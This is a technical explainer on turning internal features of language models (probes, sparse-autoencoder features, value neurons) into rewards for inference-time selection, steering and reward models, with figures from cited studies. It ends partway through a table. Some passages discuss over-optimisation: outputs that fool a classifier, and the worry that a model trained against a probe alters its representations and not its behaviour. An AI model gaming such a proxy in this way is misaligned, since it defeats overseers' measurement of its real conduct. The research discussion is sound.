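# Interpretable features as rewards during inference: how they steer a model, and whether they cause what they measure

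## What features and rewards are, and where a feature can act during inference

Given a passage, a large language model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Computing these probabilities produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have found patterns in these numbers, called features, that track properties people can name, such as the truth of a statement or a bug in a line of code. Measuring a feature while the model runs can provide a reward, a number that ranks some outputs above others. Researchers can also use the feature to change what the model writes. Both can happen during inference, when a finished model runs, as opposed to training, which sets the model's weights (its learned numbers).

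### Activations, features and how to find them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a stream of vectors. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector, adds the result back to it and passes the new vector to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position.

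A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that tracks a nameable property of the text or task. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction as an arrow through that space. The point's position along the arrow indicates how strongly the property is present. For an activation $x$ and an arrow $v$ of length 1, that position is the dot product $v \cdot x$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

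The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, adopts it along with a second hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Such directions interfere a little, so a reading along one can pick up traces of another. This is one possible reason why features are less specific when they activate weakly. For example, the strongest activations of the study's best-known feature are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while the weak ones include other San Francisco landmarks.

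A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a property from activations. Somebody chooses the property in advance, collects examples, labels each one and fits the probe to the labels. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the learned vector $\theta$ is the direction that represents the property. Li and colleagues fitted one probe to every attention head (a unit within a layer that moves information between token positions) of LLaMA-7B, an open language model. They took their labels from 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They also report a 40% difference in accuracy between their probes and the model's own answers. This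 gap is much of the reason internal features are appealing as rewards, since it suggests that the activations contain information about truth that the model does not use in its ordinary output.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each entry $i$ of the dictionary is:

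$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The constant vector $c$ is learned too. The vector $d_i$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$: the SAE adds it to the activation, in proportion to $f_i(x)$, when the feature is active. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, averaged over many activations:

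$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original. The second penalizes feature activity with weight $\lambda$, which keeps most features at zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that ReLU alone would not do this, because small positive values pass through it.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. A person or another language model names each feature after reading the passages that activate it. SAE training may not produce a feature for the property somebody wants to reward. A probe can be trained for that property, but it measures whatever its labels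 define, even if they fit the concept badly.

### Reward models, proxies and best-of-n

Developers commonly fit a chatbot to human preferences by way of a *reward model*, a model trained to give outputs a score that stands for human preference or correctness. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual construction. One takes a language model, replaces the part that outputs token probabilities with a part that outputs a single number $r$, and trains it on prompts $q$ for which people have preferred one answer, $y^+$, to another, $y^-$. The training loss is

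$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, y^+) - r(q, y^-)\big)$$

and it shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above its rival's. Only the difference enters the formula. A reward of −7 therefore has no meaning by itself, a point that Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, stresses for readers new to these models.

A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the outcome they want. The *true outcome* is the wanted property, measured independently of the proxy. The two can disagree even in ordinary cases. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, reward models frequently reverse their preference between answers after changes that preserve meaning, such as a paraphrase. A *feature score* is the number obtained by reading a feature over an output or a step, and it is also a proxy when used as a reward. In *Features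 as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) interpret a probe's output as the model's degree of belief in a concept. They check whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of claims with a score near 0.8 have the property. Calibration makes a proxy more trustworthy on the kind of text where it was checked, but does not automatically carry over to text that an optimiser has selected for its high score.

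The simplest optimiser is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ outputs for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; s(y)$$

The score $s$ may come from a reward model or a feature. Adding candidates never lowers the winning score, even if the true outcome gets worse.

### Three places where a feature can act

*Feature boosting* here means giving a feature more influence on the output during inference, by selection or by editing. It is not an established term, and the literature has separate names for the techniques, including steering, clamping and reranking. A feature can act in three places without changing the weights of the model that generates the text, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

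Suppose a user asks for two sentences about a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and the model tends to give a birth year even when it has no basis for one. Suppose also that researchers have found a direction $v$ such that activations have a larger component along $v$ when a claim is supported by evidence.

A feature can act by scoring the model's outputs. Suppose the model writes three drafts, and a probe built on $v$ reads the activations over each draft and returns 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. The user receives the third draft, which says that the birth year is uncertain. Scoring does not change how the model computes each draft, but the model has to write more drafts. The probe can also score partial outputs, and the model can then continue only from the best-scoring first sentence, for instance. Scoring can only select from the drafts the model writes, so if every draft contains an invented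 year, the selected one will too.

**Strengthening the feature in the generating model.** Now the model writes a single draft, and at each token a program replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The layers further up compute from $x'$, so the probabilities of the next token shift, and the invented year may become less likely at the moment when the model would have written it. This is *activation steering*: changing a model's activations during inference to change its output. It can bring about text that the unaltered model would almost never have produced, which is its advantage over selection and also its danger. There is a catch in the arithmetic as well. Since $v$ has length 1, the reading at that layer becomes $v \cdot x' = v \cdot x + \alpha$, so the feature rises by $\alpha$ even if the draft is no better supported than before. Whoever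 wants to know whether the push helped must look at the text, or at least at something other than the number that the push has set.

**A feature can be strengthened inside a reward model**, a second model that reads the finished drafts and scores them. Zhang and colleagues define the reward as a weighted sum of SAE features, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a confident draft with an invented year has a support activity of 0.5 and gets 1.25 from all other features, such as fluency, while a cautious draft has a support activity of 2 and gets 0.90 from the rest. With a support weight of 0.1, the confident draft wins by 1.30 to 1.10. If the weight is raised to 0.4, the cautious draft wins by 1.70 to 1.45. Other features still affect the score, whereas a probe that scores drafts directly measures only support. Because the feature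 belongs to the reward model, it tracks whether the text looks supported to a reader, not what happened inside the model that wrote it. Zhang and colleagues have to train a new reward model to obtain this weighted sum. *SteerRM* (2026) describes an edit to existing reward models that needs no retraining, but it suppresses SAE features that respond to the format of an answer instead of strengthening features.

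### Origins

Guiding a finished model by a property measured inside it predates today's chatbots. In 2019 Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached small classifiers to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. At every token they computed which change to the model's stored internal state would make a chosen topic or sentiment more likely, and took several small steps in that direction before the model picked the next token. They also noted that the same classifier could rank finished samples, so their work already covers two of the three places where a feature can act. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) describes the classifier's contribution as a reward signal. Li and colleagues replaced the step-by-step search with fixed vectors, added at a few dozen attention heads. On TruthfulQA this raised the combined score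 for truthfulness and informativeness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, though stronger pushes made a LLaMA model answer "I have no comment" more often. Work with SAE features began on small models and reached larger ones in 2024. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with such features, and Riggs looked for them in a preference model (a reward model trained on human comparisons) with 7 billion parameters. In one case, removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised the reward of the answer people had preferred from 4.79 to 6.02. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had already made a brief attempt at SAEs for reward models in 2023, on much smaller models. In 2026 Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented features as rewards, as an alternative to monitoring and steering, and used probe scores both to train a model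 and to choose among its outputs.

### Cause and optimisation

All of this leaves open whether the feature causes the behaviour or only accompanies it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. The direction in the botanist example might track how familiar the subject is, which usually correlates with support. Choosing drafts by it would still help while that correlation held, but pushing activations along it might only make the model write as though the botanist were famous. Telling these cases apart requires an *intervention*, which sets a variable instead of observing it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in several programming languages, and noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs. When they forced it to a high value on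 correct code, the model invented an error message, which is evidence of a causal effect that reading activations alone could not have provided.

A feature may also stop being informative once someone optimises it. Dathathri and colleagues observed that their method, left unchecked, soon produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier, so they added terms to keep the output close to ordinary language. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy past the point where the true outcome stops improving. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a plain-language article on the 2026 work, acknowledges the common worry that a model trained against a probe will change its representations and not its behaviour, and reports that this did not happen in the company's own set-up. How far a feature can be optimised before its score stops tracking the true outcome may well differ between choosing among drafts,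 editing activations and reweighting a reward model.

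## Turning an internal feature into a reward score

Researchers usually get a feature score from a probe or a similarly small readout of the activations, which they fit to outputs labelled by a trusted but expensive source. Scoring a new output then takes little compute. Fitting the readout is fairly routine, but it is harder to find out whether the score tracks the intended property or something that happened to occur with it in the labelled examples.

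### From labelled outputs to one number

What the score measures depends on the labels used to train the probe. For solutions to mathematics problems, the label might record whether the final answer is right. A wrong answer can come from a problem beyond the model's ability, from one fatal step, or from bad luck that another attempt would avoid, and this label does not distinguish between these cases. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared how two probes, trained on the same layers of the open reasoning model Qwen3-8B, scored wrong solutions. The probe trained on final answers scored a solution with a fatal step higher than a still recoverable one in 76% of random pairs. The probe trained on how often fresh continuations succeeded did so in only 40%. The probes' training also differed in other details, so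 the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

An output has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the readout needs a rule for pooling them. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of $T$, and $\theta$ the probe's direction. The simplest rule takes the mean:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta \cdot x_t\Big)$$

Taking the largest $\theta \cdot x_t$ instead makes the score depend on a single token. An attention probe learns a second vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts:

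$$s_{\text{att}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, \theta \cdot x_t\Big), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot x_j)}$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six pooling rules on activations from Llama-3.3-70B for detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Attention pooling, the plain mean and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best. Using only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum came close to the best rules on a set of medical dialogues, possibly because a few specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes ones. A false date in a long answer is also confined to a few tokens, and if it occupies ten tokens out of 500, it gets only 2% of the weight in the mean. This is a good reason to score claims one at a time when the reward is for factual accuracy.

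The usual check on ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random output with the property ($y^+$) scores higher than a random output without it ($y^-$), with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(y^+) > s(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(y^+) = s(y^-)\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The readout must be tested on outputs it has not seen, and all outputs for one problem should be in either the training set or the test set, or the readout can do well by recognising the problem. Splitting by problem identifier does not guarantee this, because the same problem can appear under different identifiers. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found that 298 of their 950 test items repeated problem texts from training in this way. Excluding those items lowered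 the AUC only slightly, from 0.961 to 0.955.

A feature with a high AUC can still be a poor reward, because AUC usually compares outputs across different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares drafts for the same prompt. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that the length of a question alone predicted whether a small Qwen model would answer it correctly, with an AUC of 0.77. But all drafts for a question share that length, so it can't help choose between them.

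Best-of-n needs only the ranking. A threshold, or a sum that combines the score with other rewards, also needs the score to be calibrated. Temperature scaling is a common fix for a poorly calibrated score. It divides the input of $\sigma$ by a constant fitted on held-out outputs, which does not change the ranking. Because calibration is an average, a well-calibrated score can still have large errors on a minority of cases. The correctness probe of Subhnil and colleagues was well calibrated overall, but at the end of 81% of wrong solutions containing a fatal step, it gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. Wrong solutions were a minority of the data, so these errors had little effect on the average.

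### Four probes for factual claims

Prasad and colleagues wanted a reward for factual accuracy in long answers, where checking every claim by web search is expensive. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine, law and scientific citations. They added a fixed request for detail to each prompt, which pushes the model to give names and numbers instead of hedged answers. They sampled four answers per prompt.

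The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. It first listed every checkable claim in an answer, preferring to list too many rather than too few. It then searched the web and marked each claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The researchers ran this check twice on every claim and marked those with conflicting verdicts as undecidable. This produced about 5 million labelled claims, of which 65.5% were supported and 22.9% unsupported. A typical answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

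In a second round of labelling, Gemma had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim in a short continuation. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. It found that 69.4% of the graded retractions withdrew the right thing, but only 14.7% of the graded corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

The researchers then fitted four probes to activations of the original Gemma, which has 48 layers.

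| Probe | What it predicts | Layers read | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 | Transformer with 4 layers |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 | Attention probe, 16 heads |
| Correction | Which of five grades a correction would receive | 20 | Attention probe, 32 heads |
| Retraction | Which of three grades a retraction would receive | 20 and 30 | Attention probe, 8 heads |

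All four probes use attention, but the localisation probe is a small transformer because it must make a decision at every token instead of pooling a span. The localisation and classification probes find suspicious claims. The reward is the probability that the correction and retraction probes assign to the successful grade. The "features" in the paper's title are therefore probe readouts. The scoring involves no SAE, so summaries that call them SAE features are mistaken.

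On held-out validation claims, the classification probe reached an AUC of 0.94, and Prasad and colleagues found the probes well calibrated. In use, with a threshold of 0.7, the monitor had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Its recall was 0.56, so it missed 44% of the unsupported claims, which never reached the probes that score repairs. The strict threshold explains some of the contrast with 0.94, because it lowers recall without affecting the AUC. The classification probe also faced harder conditions in use. It depended on claim boundaries found by the localisation probe, whereas Gemini had marked out the claims used in validation. It also read activations from the model after reinforcement learning, although the researchers had fitted it to the original model.

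All of these numbers depend on Gemini, which produced the training labels and, with the same prompts and tools, decided at evaluation which claims were unsupported. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probe will learn the mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches. This should catch frequent errors but could easily miss a systematic one in a narrow field.

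The paper estimates that scoring an intervention (a correction or retraction) with probes is about 90 times cheaper than with Gemini. The reinforcement learning run needed 32,768 scores at each step. Over 300 steps, Gemini's search fees would have come to $344,064, against $3,818 for computing rewards with the probes, or roughly 3.5 cents against 0.04 cents per score. The Gemini figure is an underestimate because it covers only search fees. But the comparison also omits the cost of the labels needed to fit the probes. Fitting the correction and retraction probes took about 660,000 graded interventions, which would cost about $23,000 at one search each. With that cost included, the probes are about 13 times cheaper for a single run of this length. The labels are a one-off expense, so the advantage grows if the probes remain valid and someone uses them again.

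McKenzie and colleagues report a far larger saving: their probes use about a million times less compute than language models used as monitors. They assume that the monitored model is already running, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. During training, Prasad and colleagues have to run the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma over text written by another copy, and only the readout after that takes little compute.

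### Value and "dopamine" neurons

A score for a finished answer comes too late to guide a long derivation. Xu and colleagues look for signals about unfinished solutions and ask how few coordinates of the activation, which they call "neurons", are enough to read them. They define the value $V(s_t)$ of a partial solution $s_t$ as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there.

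Their value probe is a two-layer network that estimates $V$ from the whole activation. It learns from complete solutions, each with a reward $r$ of 1 or 0 at the end. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimates at consecutive tokens, and between the last estimate and $r$, so the final result spreads backwards through the solution. To find the *value neurons*, the researchers add up the absolute weights connecting each input coordinate to the probe's first layer and remove the coordinates with the smallest sums. The AUC stays roughly level even when less than 1% of the coordinates remain.

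The *dopamine neurons* track changes in value. Their name comes from an analogy with brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected, and Xu and colleagues say plainly that they claim no biological correspondence. They cut a solution into paragraphs and let the model continue several times from each paragraph boundary. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is a Monte Carlo estimate $\hat V(s_t)$ of the value. The label for paragraph $t$ is the temporal-difference error

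$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that one can ignore it here. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 6 of 8 after it, then $\delta_t$ is about 0.5, and the paragraph has made real progress. Added up over a whole solution, the errors equal the final reward minus the value estimated at the start, so they divide the outcome among the paragraphs.

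A second two-layer probe learns to predict $\delta_t$. Its input is the activation averaged over the paragraph, with each coordinate first rescaled by its mean and spread within the response. The same pruning method then identifies the dopamine neurons. At inference, the probe's output is the score for each candidate paragraph, so no further continuations are needed. Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy when the model keeps the best-scoring paragraph.

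In the researchers' test of different settings on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated $\delta_t$ was modest, averaging 0.28 across layers. This figure covers only paragraphs where $|\delta_t|$ exceeds 0.3, a filter they apply in both training and evaluation. With a cut-off of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15, probably in part because the labels are noisy. With 8 continuations and a true value of 0.5, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18 and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, so small estimates of $\delta_t$ are largely chance. During a search, though, the probe must also score the ordinary paragraphs that the filter removes.

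Pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough to recover the signal, but there may be copies of it elsewhere. There is good evidence that the selected coordinates are not arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a base model and on two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, the top 1% of coordinates overlapped by 24 to 29% of their union, compared with an expected 0.5% for random sets. Setting value neurons to zero also makes the model worse at mathematics, but the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence.

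### Confounds and the controls that expose them

A readout may predict its labels well for the wrong reason. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, set out to find features of good reasoning and ended up with a case study of this problem. They took solutions from a reinforcement learning run, selected 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained an SAE on the activations that Llama-3.1-8B computes over them. After they kept the features that best distinguished the groups, the solutions formed two clean clusters, with a silhouette of 0.79. (The silhouette runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the other.)

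The researchers then tested whether the text of the solutions alone could explain this success. They gave a simple classifier only the words and short phrases of each solution, without activations. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three formal features together (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) gave an AUC of 0.70, and length alone gave 0.60. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the model completed its answer.

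Their other controls concern the SAE itself. Over all 16,384 features, before any selection, the silhouette was 0.005. The high silhouette after selection is therefore due in large part to choosing the features that best separated the groups and then measuring separation on the same data. An existing SAE, trained on ordinary text without the rewards, had no feature that passed the selection threshold. This could mean that filtering by reward created the pattern, or only that training on mathematical solutions did. Training an SAE on unfiltered solutions would show which, but the researchers leave that to future work.

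The evidence against interpreting these features as reasoning is strong, but the evidence that they track completeness in particular is weaker. The text classifier still scored 0.83 without digits and answer-formatting words, so it must have used other differences in wording. The score of 0.70 from form alone also varied by 0.20 between test folds. The safest conclusion is that surface text is enough to tell the groups apart, and that it carries information about completeness, among other things.

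Comparison with a text baseline is just as informative for ordinary probes. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would count as using information from the activations only if it beat the best baseline that didn't use them by 0.05. Their correctness probe reached an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven properties of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for the one with 8 billion, so the probe fell short of the required margin. Adding the probe's score to the text properties did improve prediction, which suggests that the activations contain a little extra information. A simpler classifier on the same eleven properties did worse, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe look better. Predicting the fatal step was even harder, and no single probe beat a rule based on the length of the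 solution.

Neither worked case fully meets this standard. The value neurons of Xu and colleagues average an AUC of 0.67 before the model starts to answer, against 0.62 for question length. They compare the dopamine neurons with other ways of choosing a paragraph, such as the model's own token probabilities, but not with a text classifier trained on the same $\delta_t$. Prasad and colleagues compare their reward probes with Gemma's written judgements. A text classifier trained on the same claims would show how much of the 0.94 comes from the type of claim, for example if invented citations are more common than invented places.

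Researchers can also deal with a confound before training. McKenzie and colleagues noticed that words such as "minor" and "trivial" revealed the label in their synthetic conversations, so they used a classifier based on single words to remove the examples that such words dominated. This helps only with confounds that researchers have thought of or that a word count can detect.

### A small readout or a full reward model

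Prasad and colleagues argue that a small readout is less prone to exploitable errors than a full reward model. A reward model with billions of weights can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which will go wrong on new text. A readout over fixed activations can express far fewer rules, and it should need less data because the underlying model has already learned the relevant features. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare the readout with a full reward model trained on the same labels. "Small" is also a relative term here, since the probes include a transformer and needed hundreds of thousands of labels.

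McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with whole language models more directly, training both on the same synthetic conversations and testing them on different, mostly real ones. The probes ranked conversations better than a fine-tuned Gemma with 12 billion parameters and somewhat worse than a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model found 55%. Small probes can evidently be competitive with language models on unfamiliar data, though these had the advantage of using activations from a model with 70 billion parameters.

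Neither argument helps against a confound in the labelled data. Restricting the readout rules out complicated mistakes, but a small readout can express a very simple rule like "the answer is in a box" as easily as a large model can. A restricted readout also inherits every systematic error of the grader, and it cannot recover a distinction that the activations do not contain.

A designer who uses a full model to produce the score still has to choose the training labels and the form of the output. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to judge whether a translation of a problem into formal logic was equivalent to a reference version, using labels from a logic solver. When the model scored each step and the lowest score was used as the overall score, the AUC was 0.633 with labels for individual steps and 0.827 with labels for the outcome. A new output layer that judged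 the whole translation reached 0.920. Asking the model for a one-word verdict and using the probability of "Yes" as the score gave 0.983.

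## Choosing among candidate outputs by feature score

The simplest way to use a feature score at inference is to generate several candidates and keep the one that scores highest. A candidate can be a whole output, one paragraph of a solution or a single token. This method doesn't change the generating model, and the score only has to rank candidates for the same prompt correctly.

### Best-of-n over whole outputs

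When the candidates are whole outputs, this is best-of-n. The case $n = 2$ shows what its gain depends on. Suppose each output is correct with probability $p$, and a correct output outscores an incorrect one for the same prompt with probability $A$. If both are correct, any choice is right. If exactly one is, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, the choice is right with probability $A$. The accuracy after selection is therefore

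$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A = p + p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $A = 0.8$, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. With $A = 0.5$, the second sample does not improve accuracy, and with a lower $A$, selection lowers it. The gain also shrinks when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this with a readout they call SWIFT. It joins the activations of all layers at token $t$ into one long vector. A linear map turns this vector into a token reward $r_t$ and, after $\sigma$, a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score is the gated average:

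$$s = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The readout has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, depending on the generating model, while the reward models it was compared with have roughly 7 to 13 billion. For each dataset, the researchers trained it on eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions and tested it on 500 questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, average accuracy across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rose from 45.7% with a single sample to 54.3% with 4, 58.5% with 16 and 59.7% with 64, so most of the gain came from the first four samples.

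The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models and the three pool sizes. The fine-tuned reward model is EurusRM-7B, which Guo and colleagues trained further on the same datasets and the same models' solutions.

| Dataset | SWIFT | Fine-tuned reward model | Best ready-made reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
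| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 71.7 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 77.8 | 73.8 |

The middle column compares a small readout with a full reward model fitted to similar data, a comparison Prasad and colleagues did not make for their factual probes. The small readout did better on all five datasets, though its lead on GSM8K is too small to mean much. The MATH result may overstate its advantage, because further training raised EurusRM-7B's average there by only 0.1 points, compared with 21 points on AQuA-RAT. The main comparison also omits majority voting over final answers, which needs no training and is a natural baseline for problems with short answers.

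Guo and colleagues also trained the same kind of readout on logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, almost 5 points below the version that reads activations. The activations therefore seem to contain information about correctness that a linear readout cannot get from the logits.

### Adding the feature to another score

A feature usually tracks one quality, and a user wants several. A designer can add the feature score $f$ to a base score $b$, which may come from a reward model or from the probability the generating model gives to the text:

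$$S_\lambda(y) = b(y) + \lambda f(y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much a higher feature score can make up for a lower base score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), Wu's survey of learning from rewards, describes several decoding methods with a similar form, which combine a reward with the likelihood of the next token or reasoning step.

This example uses the earlier prompt about the minor botanist, with five drafts and invented scores. The base score represents general helpfulness, and the feature score represents how well the evidence supports the claims.

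| Draft | $b$ | $f$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.20 | **2.00** | 2.20 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.50 | 1.80 | **2.30** | 3.30 | 5.80 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 3.30 | 6.30 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.00 | **3.60** | 7.60 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 3.15 | **7.90** |

Draft A, a fluent biography with an invented birth year, wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.67. B wins between 0.67 and 2, and D, which states that the year is uncertain, wins between 2 and 6. E wins above 6. It is a single well-supported but nearly useless sentence saying that little is known about the botanist. No other draft beats C on both scores, but C never wins because either B or D has a higher sum for every $\lambda$.

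The crossover points depend on the units of the feature score. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by 10, so a value that worked for one probe can't be assumed to work for another. It is sensible to set $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out prompts and measuring the true outcome. Guo and colleagues used a simpler method, rescaling SWIFT's score and a reward model's score to lie between 0 and 1 and taking the average. They also tried ranking the candidates by each score and keeping the candidate with the best rank on either list. The combinations could raise accuracy further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but did little on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead of the reward models. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of score help detect different errors.

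### Choosing a repair for a false claim

Prasad and colleagues applied best-of-n to their repairs of hallucinations, which are unsupported claims that the model presents as fact. For each hallucination, they sampled up to 256 interventions from the original Gemma, before any reinforcement learning, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of training.

The method first chooses an action (maintain, correct or retract) by majority vote among the samples. Of the samples with that action, it keeps the one with the highest score from the matching probe. The vote avoids comparing correction probe scores directly with retraction probe scores. Doing so would probably favour retractions, since withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one.

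For comparison, the researchers prompted Gemma to grade its own interventions from 1 to 10, then used these grades instead of the probe scores to choose from the same pool of samples. Success rates rose with $n$ under both methods, but only slightly with the written grades. At $n = 256$, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a strong ordering of the interventions that the model cannot reproduce when prompted for grades.

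The lead is large enough to matter in practice, but that explanation is only one of several. The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, and Gemini also decided which repairs counted as successes, whereas Gemma graded without that training. A text judge fine-tuned on the same labels would show how much of the lead comes from the activations. The ten-point scale also puts Gemma at a disadvantage, because many of the 256 candidates must share a grade and the grades cannot rank those tied for the top. A probability taken from the judge's output, like the verdict scores of Singh and colleagues, would separate most of them.

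Selection still helped after reinforcement learning, but less than before. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly through other parts of the pipeline, and was slightly less effective with a single sample than with the best of 32.

### Searching paragraph by paragraph

In whole-output selection, one bad step can spoil an otherwise good solution. Step-by-step search makes the choice earlier:

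1. From the current partial solution, sample $K$ candidates for the next paragraph.
2. Score each candidate and append the best one to the solution.
3. Repeat until the model gives a final answer.

Choosing among candidates at every paragraph can work much better than choosing among whole solutions, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose a solution has ten paragraphs, each sound with probability 0.8 regardless of the others, and a single unsound paragraph ruins it. One attempt succeeds 11% of the time. With a perfect scorer, best-of-4 over whole solutions succeeds 37% of the time, while choosing the best of four at every paragraph succeeds 98% of the time for about the same amount of generated text. But choosing at every paragraph requires the scorer to be right ten times in a row. If its choice is sound only 95% of the time, the success rate falls to 60%. Real models can sometimes correct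 an earlier mistake, which the calculation leaves out.

Xu and colleagues ran this search with $K = 4$ and their dopamine probe, which predicts how much a paragraph changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Smaller Qwen | Larger Qwen | Llama-3.1-8B |
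|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine probe | 72.3 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 54.6 |
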